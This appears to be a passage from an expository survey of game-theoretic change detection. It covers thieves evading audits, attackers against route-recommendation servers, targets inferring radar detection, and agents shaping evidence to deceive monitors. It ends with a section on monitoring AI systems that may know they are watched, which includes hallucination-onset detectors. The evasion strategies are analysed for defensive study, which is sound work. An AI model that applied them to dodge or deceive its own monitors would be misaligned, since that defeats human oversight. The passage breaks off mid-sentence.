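$$\frac{v''}{2v'} - \frac{1}{1-p} - r\,v\,v' = 0 .$$

Suppose the city acts when its belief reaches a threshold $b$. The thief can take nothing after that, so $v(b) = 0$. At the other extreme, $v$ grows without limit as the belief approaches zero. With these two conditions the solution is

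$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2r}\,v(p)\big) = 1 - \frac12\cdot\frac{p/(1-p)}{b/(1-b)} ,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

The city chooses $b$ so that it would gain nothing by acting slightly sooner or slightly later. Ekström and colleagues impose this by requiring the city's expected cost to flatten out as it reaches $M$, which gives

$$b = \frac{M\pi\sqrt r}{\sqrt\pi + 2M\sqrt r} .$$

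For the coin route, suppose that the discount rate is 0.04% per working day, or about 10% a year, and that replacing the collector costs 5,000 dollars ($M = 25$). The city then acts when it is 57% sure that there is a thief. If the city is 5% sure at the start, the thief begins by taking about 13.70 dollars a day. He takes less as suspicion rises, down to about 4.50 dollars a day at the 57% threshold.

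### The same rule without beliefs

Ekström and colleagues point out that in equilibrium the thief's remaining value $V_t = v(p_t)$ follows the balance:

$$dV_t = dY_t + r\,V_t\,dt .$$

Like a savings account, the value earns interest at rate $r$ and falls by one dollar for every dollar stolen. Solving the equation gives an alarm rule that doesn't require computing any beliefs. A clerk adds up the shortfalls, counting surpluses as negative and discounting each amount back to the first day, and the city acts when the total reaches $v(p)$.

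The noise averages zero, so under any pattern of theft that eventually triggers the alarm, the discounted thefts average exactly $v(p)$. The thief can steal quickly or slowly, or pause when the total is high, without changing the expected sum. Following the total therefore doesn't help him, although a collector who could pause gained a great deal from following CUSUM's statistic. The thief also has no strict reason to choose the equilibrium rate, which matters because it is the one that makes the city's rule a best reply.

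The rule also limits the chance of ever accusing an honest collector. A thief is certain to trigger it eventually, and the belief at the alarm is $b$. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an honest collector ever triggers it must be the prior odds of theft divided by the odds at the threshold. For the coin route with $M$ at 5,000 dollars, the formulas give:

| City's initial belief in a thief | Chance of ever accusing an honest collector | Thief's expected total (discounted) | Thief's initial rate per day |
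|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 18,800 dollars | 16.80 dollars |
| 5% | 4.0% | 14,500 dollars | 13.70 dollars |
| 20% | 19% | 9,200 dollars | 10.00 dollars |

Like the plain-sum test, this rule never resets. Resetting is unnecessary because the thief in this game is either there from the first day or not there at all. But without resets, the rule is slow to detect careless thieves. Someone who takes 200 dollars a day lasts about 74 days at a prior of 5%, compared with 15 under CUSUM at $\gamma = 10{,}000$.

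### When the alarm has to be a lottery

The equilibrium with a fixed threshold exists only if

$$M \le \frac{\sqrt\pi}{2\sqrt r},$$

which is about 8,860 dollars for the coin route. To see why, consider what the city gains by waiting one more day at the threshold. It saves a day's interest on the cost of acting, $rM$, and it loses whatever the thief is expected to steal that day. From the formula for $v$, the thief's rate at the threshold is $2\sqrt{r/\pi}$, however large $M$ is. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if

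$$2b\sqrt{\frac r\pi} \;\ge\; rM ,$$

and with the formula for $b$ this reduces to the limit on $M$. At the limit itself, the threshold is $\pi/4$, or about 79%.

Suppose acting costs the city 15,000 dollars, perhaps because the collector can sue. Interest on that sum is 6 dollars a day. If the alarm is certain to sound at a known threshold, a thief slows to stealing 4.50 dollars a day as he approaches it. That is less than the interest, so the city would rather let him continue, even if it were sure of his guilt, and its threat to act is not credible. But a city that never acted would face unlimited theft, so never acting can't be an equilibrium either.

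Ekström and colleagues resolve this by letting the city randomize. Below a belief $b$ (now given by a different equation) it does nothing, and at a higher belief $a$ it acts for certain. Between the two, it acts at random with a daily rate of

$$\beta(p) = \frac{rM}{2v(p)} - r .$$

The city will randomize only if acting and waiting cost it the same. The expected theft per day must equal the interest saved, so $p\,\lambda(p) = rM$, and the thief steals at rate $rM/p$. The condition that the thief is also indifferent then determines $\beta$. Near $a$ he has little left to lose, so only a rapidly rising risk of an alarm keeps him from stealing faster.

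When $M$ is 15,000 dollars, $b$ is about 91% and $a$ is about 95%. The alarm rate is about 1 in 2,600 per day at the lower end of this range and rises without limit towards the upper end. Within the range, the thief takes between 6.30 and 6.60 dollars a day, more than the 4.50 he would take just before a certain alarm. With an initial belief of 5%, he expects to take about 20,900 dollars in total, up from 14,500 when acting cost 5,000. An honest collector's lifetime risk falls to less than 0.6%.

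Ekström and colleagues prove that this pair of plans is an equilibrium, but they don't prove that every equilibrium for large $M$ involves randomization. The city is indifferent in the random range, so it has no incentive to follow the prescribed odds. In practice, a manager who dislikes accusing people could keep putting it off, and if the thief expects that, the equilibrium breaks down.

### An effective manager and a possible rival

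Unlike the thief, who wants to stay hidden, the agent in *A controller-stopper-game with hidden controller type* (Bodnariu and Lindensjö, 2023) would gain from being found out. The owner of an asset employs a manager who may be ineffective. An effective manager chooses between high and low effort, and either gives the owner a positive average income after the manager's salary. High effort brings in more, but at a cost to the manager. An ineffective manager can't affect the income but still draws the salary, so the owner loses money on average. The owner sees only the noisy income and can end the arrangement at any time.

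The belief $p_t$ is now the probability that the manager is effective. Bodnariu and Lindensjö find an equilibrium with two thresholds. The owner ends the arrangement when $p_t$ falls to the lower threshold. An effective manager works hard when $p_t$ is below the upper threshold and less hard when it is above.

The manager works harder as dismissal approaches, which speeds up the flow of evidence, whereas the thief slows it by stealing less as the alarm approaches. The manager's owner therefore learns fastest when the decision is close. Both the manager and the owner want the truth to come out, so their game isn't a contest in the usual sense, and whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the exact payoffs. Bodnariu and Lindensjö prove that one exists under certain restrictions on the parameters, and that it remains an equilibrium if the manager may base effort on the whole history of income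 instead of only on the current belief.

Ekström, Milazzo and Olofsson (2022), in *The de Finetti problem with uncertain competition*, study an opponent who acts only once. An owner draws income from a resource whose value grows on average but fluctuates. With probability $p$, there is a rival who can choose when to seize everything that remains. The rival leaves no trace before he acts, so the owner's only evidence about whether he exists is that nothing has happened yet.

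Without a rival, the owner would let the resource grow to a level $B$ and take out only the excess. Let $V(x)$ be the value of doing this from a starting level $x$. With a possible rival, the owner starts to withdraw at a lower level $b(p)$. The rival randomizes his strike, because if he struck at a predictable moment the owner could empty the resource just before it. For a resource at or below $b(p)$, the owner's equilibrium value is

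$$(1-p)\,V(x) .$$

The owner could get the same value by ignoring the rival and receiving nothing if the rival exists. So the owner's precautions don't raise the equilibrium value above this amount, although abandoning them would let the rival wait and take more.

In the numerical example, an owner who is sure of being alone waits until the resource reaches about 1.12. If the probability of a rival is 72%, the owner starts withdrawing at about 0.26, and above roughly 90% the owner takes everything at once. The belief in a rival falls while the resource reaches new highs without a strike. This belief can reach exactly zero in finite time, because an equilibrium rival would have struck before the resource reached $B$. By contrast, Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson prove that the city's belief in a salami slicer never reaches zero.

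For the city, the lesson is to empty the meters more often, which limits what a collector can drive off with.

### Corrupting a signal that coordinates players

An agent can also do harm by corrupting information that others rely on. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, consider a map server that recommends routes to drivers. It draws a set of recommendations from a known distribution and tells each driver only their own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no driver can gain by ignoring the advice while the others follow it. An attacker takes over the server at some time and changes the distribution to harm one driver. The victim sees only their own results and must decide when to stop trusting the server.

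Let $U_k$ be the victim's utility in round $k$, with distribution $f_0$ under honest advice and $g$ under attack. In this zero-sum game, the attacker gains the utility the victim loses between the start of the attack and the alarm, and a false alarm reduces the victim's utility by $C$. The choice of $\gamma$ depends on these payoffs. For large $C$, the best average run length is about $C$ divided by the victim's average utility in an honest round.

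If the attack costs the victim $\ell$ per round on average, Lorden's law puts the total damage at about

$$\ell\;\frac{\log\gamma}{D(g\|f_0)} .$$

The attacker therefore wants as much harm as possible per unit of KL divergence. Kazari and colleagues solve this in two steps. For a given divergence, the most harmful distribution is a "tilted" version of the honest one:

$$g_\eta(u) = \frac{f_0(u)\,e^{-\eta u}}{\sum_m f_0(m)\,e^{-\eta m}} , \qquad \eta > 0 .$$

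Tilting makes bad outcomes more likely, and it raises the probability of the worst ones by the largest factor. For a normal distribution, tilting only shifts the mean, so a collector who skims the same amount every day is already using the best form of skimming.

The second step is to choose $\eta$. As with skimming, a weaker attack does more harm per unit of divergence, so the attacker would keep weakening it indefinitely. Kazari and colleagues prevent this by assuming that the attacker wants to cause a loss of at least $\varepsilon$ per round, and the best attack then causes exactly $\varepsilon$. Because they hold $\varepsilon$ fixed while $C$ grows, their result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to $\gamma$ and so does damage of order $\sqrt\gamma$.

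The victim's detector, a generalised CUSUM, runs an ordinary CUSUM for the weakest allowed attack. To catch stronger attacks sooner, it also compares the total utility over each of several recent windows with a limit. For large $\gamma$, its delay against any tilted attack is about $\log\gamma/D(g_\eta\|f_0)$, which is the best possible.

The attacker's plan is best among all distributions that cause the victim an average loss of at least $\varepsilon$ per round, but the victim's guarantee covers only tilted attacks. Kazari and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the detector might do more damage with some other distribution. That warning seems too cautious for large $\gamma$. The log-likelihood ratio of a tilted distribution is a linear function of utility, so its drift depends only on the victim's average loss. Any attack that causes an average loss of at least $\varepsilon$ in every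 round therefore gives the CUSUM at least the drift it was designed for. A larger loss raises the drift proportionally more than the harm per round, so to leading order the total harm can't exceed the tilted attack's. This argument doesn't cover an attacker who pauses between rounds, which the model excludes.

Kazari and colleagues first tested the detector on a two-player game with an average utility of 6.08 per round and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. At an average run length of 50,000 rounds, detection took around 500 rounds and the damage stayed below 250. The leading-order formula gives about 600 rounds. They suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ based on the length of the game. Over 500 rounds, an attack weaker than 0.5 per round can't reduce the victim's total utility by more than 250, or about 8% of its expected value.

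The traffic test uses a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. Its 528 players each choose among five routes, which gives $5^{528}$ possible outcomes, too many to compute an exact correlated equilibrium. Kazari and colleagues instead used a learning algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium of a slightly weaker kind, and sorted the victim's utility into 1,000 levels. The average utility was 4.77 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.1, a loss of about 2% per round. They ran 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 rounds for each of five cases: three tilted attacks, one randomly chosen attack and no attack.

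They report that the detector caught the attacks promptly and limited the damage. The weakest attack had $\eta = 0.18$, which implies a divergence of roughly 0.009 per round. For an average run length of 5,000 rounds, the formula gives a delay of about 950 rounds and a loss of about 95, equal to some 20 rounds of normal utility. That is a long delay, but probably about as short as possible for a 2% change. The test also shows that the method can work when the honest distribution comes from a learning algorithm and a rough grouping of outcomes. The test didn't include an attacker who stops and starts.

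### What the players have to know

The salami slicer game requires a probability that a thief exists. Fraud surveys don't supply it, because they count only detected thefts and give little information about how many collectors are honest. The table suggests that a moderate error isn't ruinous for the city. If the city's initial belief is 1% instead of 5%, the thief's expected total rises by about 30%. Setting the belief too high mainly harms honest collectors, whose risk of being accused rises almost in proportion to it.

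The assumptions about payoffs are a more serious problem, especially the one about the thief's patience. The cap on discounted theft assumes that the thief discounts at the same rate as the city. While the collector stays honest, the value $V_t$ grows on average at that rate. A thief who waits ten working years before starting can expect to take about 39,000 dollars, which is 2.7 times the 14,500 he could expect by starting at once. This average includes the chance that a false alarm removes him before he starts. At the shared discount rate, the larger sum is worth exactly as much as stealing from the first day. To a thief who doesn't mind waiting, it is worth far more, and the amount he can expect keeps growing the longer he waits.

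The equilibrium also assumes common knowledge: both sides know the probability and the payoffs, know that the other side knows them, and so on. The thief needs this to work out the city's belief, and the city needs it to interpret a shortfall. The cap holds without common knowledge, because once the city has fixed its rule, no theft plan beats $v(p)$ on average at the shared discount rate, even if the thief understands the city perfectly. But the city's belief is correct only if the thief steals at the equilibrium rate. Against a clumsier thief, the formula's 57% is not an accurate belief, and the city could often have acted much earlier.

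Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson call their model stylized and note that in reality a thief might come and go, there might be several thieves, and the victim's funds are limited. They also require thefts to be continuous, arguing that a sudden large theft would reveal the thief at once. That is reasonable for a thief who repeatedly takes small amounts, but it excludes one who takes a large sum and flees, such as a collector who drives off with the coins.

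In Kazari and colleagues' game, the victim needs to know the honest distribution of utilities and choose a value for $\varepsilon$, the smallest loss per round worth worrying about. The game doesn't require a probability of attack. The victim's bound also doesn't depend on the attacker's true motives, because an attacker with other aims can only do the victim less harm than one whose sole aim is harm. In a short game, the number of rounds gives a natural value for $\varepsilon$, but a city that will be collecting coins for decades has no such limit from which to set it.

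## What the agent knows about the test, and who commits first

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side commits first. But if a city publishes its test, or uses the same test long enough for collectors to work it out, collectors can decide how to steal based on the test, so the city has to choose it with their response in mind. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist who introduced the idea in 1934 for pricing. The side that commits first is called the leader, and the other is called the follower.

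A leader judges each test by the loss after the follower's reply. A city that expects a reply should therefore publish the CUSUM built for 6.60-dollar thefts, which limits a steady thief to about 15,400 dollars, instead of the one built for 200-dollar thefts, which lets him take nearly 58,000 dollars.

### What the monitor gains by committing

Researchers have studied this most closely in inspection games, which grew out of arms control problems in the 1960s (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*). In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) divide leadership into announcing a strategy and being bound to it. They point out that an inspector can credibly do both, while someone who intends to break the rules can't.

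An example with invented numbers shows why this can be worth a lot. Each day a collector can steal 200 dollars, and the city can pay 40 dollars for an audit that always finds a theft. A collector who is caught returns the money and loses a job worth 5,000 dollars to him. If the chance of an audit is $q$, a theft is worth $200(1-q) - 5000q$ dollars to him on average, which is positive only when $q$ is below about 3.8%.

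Without commitment, the city audits only if it expects to recover at least 40 dollars, so the chance of theft has to be at least 20%. In equilibrium, the collector steals on 20% of days, the city audits on 3.8% of them, and the city loses 40 dollars a day on average. If the city commits to auditing on 4% of days, the collector does better by staying honest, and the city pays only 1.60 dollars a day. But the city then has to keep auditing an honest collector, and it could save money by skipping the audits. If collectors expect it to skip them, the thefts resume.

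Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same effect when an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without commitment, but committing to it makes the other side obey as long as inspections remain, when it would otherwise sometimes break the rules.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies announced procedures that can raise false alarms. Under its assumptions, the announcement again leads the other side to obey the rules. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the inspector's problem then reduces to simple statistical criteria, which in the more complex cases are the average run lengths under legal and illegal behaviour. CUSUM trades off the same two quantities, so the classical criteria can also be derived from a game.

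### Thresholds that follow the stakes

A leader can also vary the threshold over time. In the earlier example, an intruder copies a company's files in the month before a merger and can expect to take about 75 units if the CUSUM threshold is constant at 8.52. Suppose the company instead lowers the threshold to 6.2 for the 21 working days of that month and raises it to 12 for the rest of the year. By the Brownian formulas, the intruder's best plan then yields about 52 units, and the company has no more false alarms a year than before.

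Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, showed how to compute such thresholds when the attacker chooses only when to start. Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection*, also let the attacker choose the type of attack. Their attacker knows all the thresholds in advance and continues until the alarm.

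The day has $T$ periods, with threshold $\eta_k$ in period $k$. An attack of type $\lambda$ that starts in period $k_a$ does damage $D(k,\lambda)$ in each period until the alarm in period $\sigma$. The defender's loss is

$$N\,C_d \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{T} C_f\,FP(\eta_k) \;+\; \sum_{k=k_a}^{\sigma} D(k,\lambda),$$

where $N$ is the number of times the threshold changes, $C_d$ is the cost of each change, $FP(\eta_k)$ is the chance of a false alarm in period $k$, and $C_f$ is the cost of investigating one. For each threshold and type of attack, the model uses a single delay $\delta(\eta,\lambda)$ instead of a random one. The alarm comes in the first period when $\delta(\eta_k,\lambda) \le k-k_a$, so lowering the threshold can expose an attack already under way.

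One can find the best fixed threshold by trying each candidate, working out the most damaging attack against it, and keeping the candidate with the lowest loss. That approach fails for time-varying thresholds, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of periods. Ghafouri and colleagues instead set a cap on the damage and work backwards from the end of the day. In each period, the best choice depends only on the previous threshold and on how long an attack of each type could have been running undetected. This gives the lowest-cost thresholds that keep the damage from every attack within the cap. They repeat the calculation with the cap set to each amount of damage an attack could do, and keep the cap with the lowest sum of damage and costs. The running time is polynomial in the number of periods but exponential in the number of attack types.

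The test case is the contamination of a water supply, based on six weeks of readings from a US utility. The attacker chooses among six strengths of contamination, and the damage rises with the demand for water at that time of day. A day has 144 ten-minute periods. Each false alarm adds 10 to the total loss, and each threshold change adds 1. The false-alarm loss in the table is the total loss minus the losses from damage and threshold changes.

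| | Fixed threshold | Time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | between 0.4 and 16.4 |
| Attacker's best starting period | 44 | 116 |
| Periods until detection | 6 | 4 |
| Damage | 144 | 120 |
| Cost of false alarms | 78 | 59 |
| Cost of threshold changes | 0 | 9 |
| Total loss | 222 | 188 |

The time-varying thresholds reduce the loss by 16%. They do less well as the cost of changing the threshold rises, and above about 13.5 per change a fixed threshold is best. In 42 simulated days, the average loss with time-varying thresholds was 196, close to the predicted 188.

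The attacker's best starting time moves to another part of the day when the thresholds change. The defender therefore has to protect all the dangerous periods at once, because an attacker will choose the weakest one, whereas the timing of a burst pipe doesn't depend on the thresholds. Ghafouri and colleagues also computed thresholds for an equal mix of attacks and random faults. Against attacks alone, these did much worse than thresholds designed only for attacks. The attack-only thresholds did almost as well against the mix as the ones designed for it. They are lax when demand is low, but a fault then does little harm.

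### One hidden inspection

Because the water utility announces a definite plan, the attacker can find its weakest point. A leader can avoid this by choosing its plan at random and announcing only the probabilities. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, Diamond (1982) worked out the best way to randomize the timing of a fixed number of hidden inspections.

In the simplest case, the city makes one hidden check during the year, perhaps with marked coins, and a full audit at the end. Either one always reveals a theft that has already begun. The collector doesn't notice the hidden check unless it reveals a theft, and wants the theft to last as long as possible. Let the year run from 0 to 1. If the check comes at time $s$ and the theft starts at time $t$, the theft lasts $s-t$ when $t<s$ and $1-t$ otherwise.

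If the collector knows $s$, he can start at once and continue until $s$, or start right after the check and continue for $1-s$. The longer of these is at least half a year, so the city's best date when he knows it is $s=\tfrac12$, which allows a delay of $\tfrac12$.

Now suppose that the city draws the date at random from the density

$$h(s)=\frac{1}{1-s}, \qquad 0\le s\le b, \qquad b = 1-\frac1e\approx 0.63 .$$

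This density integrates to $-\ln(1-b)=-\ln(1/e)=1$, as it should. For a theft that starts at time $t\le b$, the expected delay is

$$\int_0^t\frac{1-t}{1-s}\,ds+\int_t^b\frac{s-t}{1-s}\,ds .$$

The first integral covers checks that came before the theft, and the second covers checks that catch it. Since $\frac{s-t}{1-s}=\frac{1-t}{1-s}-1$, the sum is

$$(1-t)\int_0^b\frac{ds}{1-s}-(b-t)=(1-t)-(b-t)=1-b=\frac1e .$$

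So every starting time up to $b$ gives the same expected delay, about 0.37 of a year. Starting after $b$ avoids the check but leaves less than $1/e$ of the year. In a working year of 250 days, the random check limits the collector to 92 days of theft on average, compared with 125 for a known check at mid-year. If the collector steals 20 dollars a day, the expected total falls from 2,500 dollars to about 1,840.

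No other lottery does better, because the collector has a random plan of his own that guarantees $1/e$. He starts at once with probability $1/e$, and otherwise chooses a later time so that the probability of having started by time $t$ is $\frac{1}{e(1-t)}$, which reaches 1 at $t=b$. Against a check at any time $s\le b$, the expected delay is

$$\frac se+\int_0^s\frac{s-t}{e(1-t)^2}\,dt+\int_s^b\frac{1-t}{e(1-t)^2}\,dt .$$

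The two integrals equal $\frac1e\big[-\ln(1-s)-s\big]$ and $\frac1e\big[1+\ln(1-s)\big]$, so the total is again $1/e$. A check later than $b$ only gives the collector more time.

Both sides have to randomize. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, explain that if the collector always started stealing at the same time, the city would check right afterwards, and the collector would then want to start a little later. The distribution of the check date also matters. If every date in the year is equally likely, a collector who starts stealing on the first day still goes undetected for half a year on average, no less than with a known mid-year check.

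To draw from the right density, the city picks a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and checks at time $1-e^{-U}$. Avenhaus and Krieger show that when there are several hidden checks, one random number still determines all the dates, each in its own part of the year. The table compares the resulting delays, as fractions of a year, with those for known dates at equal intervals.

| Checks before the final audit | Known dates | Best random dates |
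|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| $k$, for large $k$ | $1/(k+1)$ | about $1/(2k+\tfrac23)$ |

With many checks, randomizing the dates cuts the worst delay roughly in half.

Rothenstein and Zamir extend the single check to one that misses a theft with probability $\beta$ and accuses an honest collector with probability $\alpha$. A false accusation tells the collector that the check is over, so he starts stealing at once. The expected delay becomes

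$$\frac{\alpha+(1-\beta)(1-\alpha)^{(1-\beta+\alpha)/\alpha}}{1-\beta+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\beta=20\%$, this is 0.45 of a year, or 113 days. Missed thefts account for nearly all of the increase, since false accusations alone would raise the delay only from 92 days to 93.

### A public rule and a secret draw

The city could print the density $1/(1-s)$ on the collectors' contracts without losing anything, as long as it keeps the date drawn for the current year secret. The calculation above already assumes that the collector knows the density and picks the best reply. The same is true in every zero-sum game that has a solution. Avenhaus and Krieger note that, by the minimax theorem, a player can announce a randomized strategy and stick to it without lowering its guaranteed payoff.

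If that date leaks, the city is worse off than if it had never randomized. The collector starts on the first day when the check falls in the second half of the year, and right after the check when it falls in the first half. The average delay is then

$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{1-s}{1-s}\,ds+\int_{1/2}^{b}\frac{s}{1-s}\,ds\approx 0.50+0.17=0.67 ,$$

or 169 days, compared with 125 for a known check at mid-year. The check must also stay hidden after it has happened. A collector who can see it take place can wait for it and then steal until the final audit, which gives him 158 days on average.

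A secret date that stays the same every year protects the city only until someone learns it. If the city draws a new date at random each year, knowing every past date doesn't help the collector.

Keeping a test secret can also help the city less than choosing a better one. Suppose the city tells nobody that it uses the CUSUM built for 200-dollar thefts, and a cautious collector takes only 6.60 dollars a day. By the Brownian formulas, he steals for about 6,500 days and takes about 43,000 dollars. That is less than the 58,000 he could take if he knew the test, but nearly three times the most a steady thief could take if the city published the test built for 6.60-dollar thefts.

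CUSUM adds no randomness of its own, so a collector who knows the test and sees the takings can track its statistic and keep stealing for years, as the example with pauses showed. If a hidden check is added at a random time, he can't calculate when it will happen. A thief also can't predict the random alarms in the salami slicer game or the coin toss in Tajer's small example, even if he knows the exact odds.

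### When the agent watches the monitor

An agent can also learn from what the monitor does after an alarm. If the city starts recounting one collector's coins, he may guess that his route is under suspicion and stop before an investigation finds anything. *Inverse Quickest Change Detection* (Baba, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) treats this guess as a detection problem of its own. The monitor is a radar, and the agent is a target that enters the radar's range and tries to infer when the radar has detected it.

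The radar runs Shiryaev's test and declares a detection at time $T$, when the probability that the target has arrived reaches a threshold. It then behaves differently, for example by changing its beam or its transmission power. The target knows when it arrived but doesn't see the radar's measurements. It sees only noisy signs $g_1,g_2,\dots$ of the radar's behaviour, which follow one distribution before the detection and another afterwards. From these it estimates

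$$\lambda_t=\mathbb{P}\big(T\le t \,\big|\, T>\nu,\; g_1,\dots,g_t\big),$$

the probability that the radar has already detected it, given that the radar did not raise a false alarm before the target arrived. When $\lambda_t$ reaches a threshold, the target concludes that the radar has noticed it. For the target, a false alarm means reaching this conclusion too early, so it faces the same choice between fast detection and few false alarms as the radar does.

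No simple formula gives $\lambda_t$, so Baba and colleagues approximate it by simulating many possible histories of the radar's belief and giving more weight to those that fit the behaviour the target has seen. In their simulations, the target's arrival shifts the mean of the radar's data by 1.1 standard deviations, and the radar's detection shifts its visible behaviour by the same amount. At the same false-alarm rate, the target recognized the detection sooner with their method than with either of two simpler ones, which were simulating histories without using the radar's behaviour and running a CUSUM on the behaviour without using the time of arrival.

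The radar gained little by keeping its threshold secret. A target that had to estimate the threshold recognized the detection about as quickly as one that knew it, although its estimates were typically off by up to 8%. An error of that size has little effect on timing. A true threshold of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and an estimate 8% lower, 0.874, corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1. At the average rate in these simulations, the radar gathers enough evidence to close that gap in fewer than two observations. Baba and colleagues don't prove that the estimate converges to the true threshold.

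The target needs a roughly correct model of how the radar's data and behaviour change. It did nearly as well when it divided its belief among 216 candidate models as when it knew the true one. When it relied on a single model that was badly wrong, it detected the change noticeably more slowly, especially when it had to keep false alarms rare.

In this model, the radar's design doesn't account for the target watching it. If the radar behaved the same before and after a detection, the target would learn nothing from watching and could only estimate how long a detection usually takes. A city can get some of this benefit by opening an investigation without changing anything the collector sees.

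### When the agent designs the evidence

The agent can also be the leader if it controls the information the monitor receives. *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing* (Budkuley and Choudhari, 2026) gives the example of a fund that holds a failing asset and wants to sell it before a rating agency notices. The fund controls the financial data it shares, and the agency can pay for forensic checks.

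Their model adds a designer to Shiryaev's Bayesian problem. In each period, the monitor picks a probe $F_t$ from a fixed list, at a cost $C(F_t)$, and receives a signal. For every probe, the agent has chosen in advance the distribution of signals before the change and the distribution after it. The monitor knows these distributions and tries to minimize the expected value of

$$c_1\mathbf 1\{T<\Lambda\}+c_2\,(T-\Lambda)^+ +\sum_{t=1}^{T}C(F_t),$$

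where $\Lambda$ is the first period after the change, $c_1$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_2$ is the cost of each period of delay.

Budkuley and Choudhari show that the monitor should choose each probe by weighing its cost against the expected value of what it reveals, and should stop when the probability that the change has happened reaches a threshold. They let this threshold depend on the monitor's full belief about the date of the change, but in their model it can be constant once the agent has fixed the signals. The chance of a change is the same in every period after the first, and past delay costs cannot be changed, so the next decision depends only on the current probability.

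The method for finding the agent's best design comes from Bayesian persuasion, the theory of how one party can influence another by choosing what information to release. In a one-day example, suppose the city believes with probability 0.6 that a theft is under way, and acts only if that probability is above one half. With no further information, it will act. The collector sets up a reporting system that shows "normal" whenever there is no theft, and in two thirds of cases when there is one. A "normal" report is then equally likely to come from a day with a theft as from a day without one, so it lowers the city's belief to exactly one half, and the city does nothing. The city therefore fails to act on two thirds of thefts, even though it knows how the reporting system works.

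The city's belief can rise or fall after a report, but its average over all reports must equal the original 0.6. The collector here splits 0.6 into a belief of 0.5, which occurs 80% of the time, and a belief of 1, which occurs 20% of the time. On a graph of the agent's payoff against the monitor's belief, the best average payoff from any such split lies on the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph. Finding this curve is called concavification. Budkuley and Choudhari conclude that the agent's best payoff in the full problem is also the height of this curve at the monitor's initial belief, except that the payoff is graphed against the monitor's belief at the moment of stopping instead of its belief after a single report.

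Their argument supports this height as an upper limit if the payoff depends only on the final belief, but it doesn't show that the agent can always reach it. The model allows only one distribution of signals before the change and one after it, so some splits may be impossible. In the paper's example, the signal in period 1 distinguishes a change in period 0 from a change in period 1, although the model gives both the same distribution. The agent there also wants a timely alarm, and raises its payoff from 0 to 0.2 by releasing information. Complete honesty would also earn it 0.2, so the gain isn't due to deception.

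The claim about probing has a similar weakness. In their introduction, Budkuley and Choudhari write that the agent can achieve strictly less when the monitor can probe, but they prove only that it can't achieve more. Since the agent designs the signals for every probe, it can make the costlier probes exactly as informative as the cheapest. The monitor then has no reason to use them, and the agent does at least as well as if only the cheapest probe existed.

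Probing does limit deception when the agent can't influence the probe's result. Suppose that in the one-day example a false accusation and a missed theft each cost the city 1 unit, and a hidden camera that always reveals the truth costs 0.1. The city will use the camera whenever its belief is between 0.1 and 0.9, so a "normal" report that leaves the belief at one half no longer protects the collector. The collector's best system must bring the belief down to 0.1, which means it can show "normal" for only about 7% of thefts instead of two thirds. The city never uses the camera, because each report leaves it either confident enough to do nothing or certain of the theft.

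## Monitoring AI systems that may know they are watched

A city that counts coins gets one number a day. An AI system produces text, code and commands to other software, and someone has to turn these into numbers before a detection test can use them. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, sets out how to do this. Each completed interaction is a triple

$$X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t),$$

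where $P_t$ is the prompt with any other context, $R_t$ is the model's response, and $U_t$ is whatever feedback follows, such as a user's correction or the output of a tool. The monitor reduces each triple to a score $Z_t$. The score might be 1 if the response contains an error and 0 if not, or it might record a refusal, an unauthorised tool call, or a second model's rating of the answer. The alarm comes when a statistic computed from the scores passes a threshold, as with CUSUM.

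The scores are rarely independent, because a user's next prompt depends on the last response. Xie therefore suggests defining a change as a shift in the distribution of the score given everything that came before it. The shift may come from the model, its users, the documents it retrieves, its tools or the operator's refusal policy. An alarm doesn't show which of these changed, so it can only prompt an investigation.

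### Three working monitors

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, monitors single answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The change time is the last token before the model starts making things up. The test data are 2,700 answers, and human annotators found invented passages in 943 of them. The monitor has 33 measurements for each token, including the probability that the writing model assigned to it. Itkin estimates that the KL divergence between these measurements on faithful and invented text is about 3.5 per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's law gives a minimum delay of $\log 100/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens.

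Real detectors are much slower. The fastest is a learned CUSUM. Itkin trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from token to token, to estimate the probability that the current token is invented. The log odds, minus a constant, then replace the log-likelihood ratio in CUSUM. The table compares this detector with simpler ones at the same false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Average delay when it catches the onset (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
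|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a fixed limit | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The fastest detector also catches the fewest onsets, and a detector can look fast because it misses the hard cases. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate is also high. An answer has about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, about 70% of entirely faithful answers would trigger at least one.

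Most of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens comes from the score. Let $Y$ be the amount that one token adds to the CUSUM statistic before any reset, and let $\omega$ be the positive number for which

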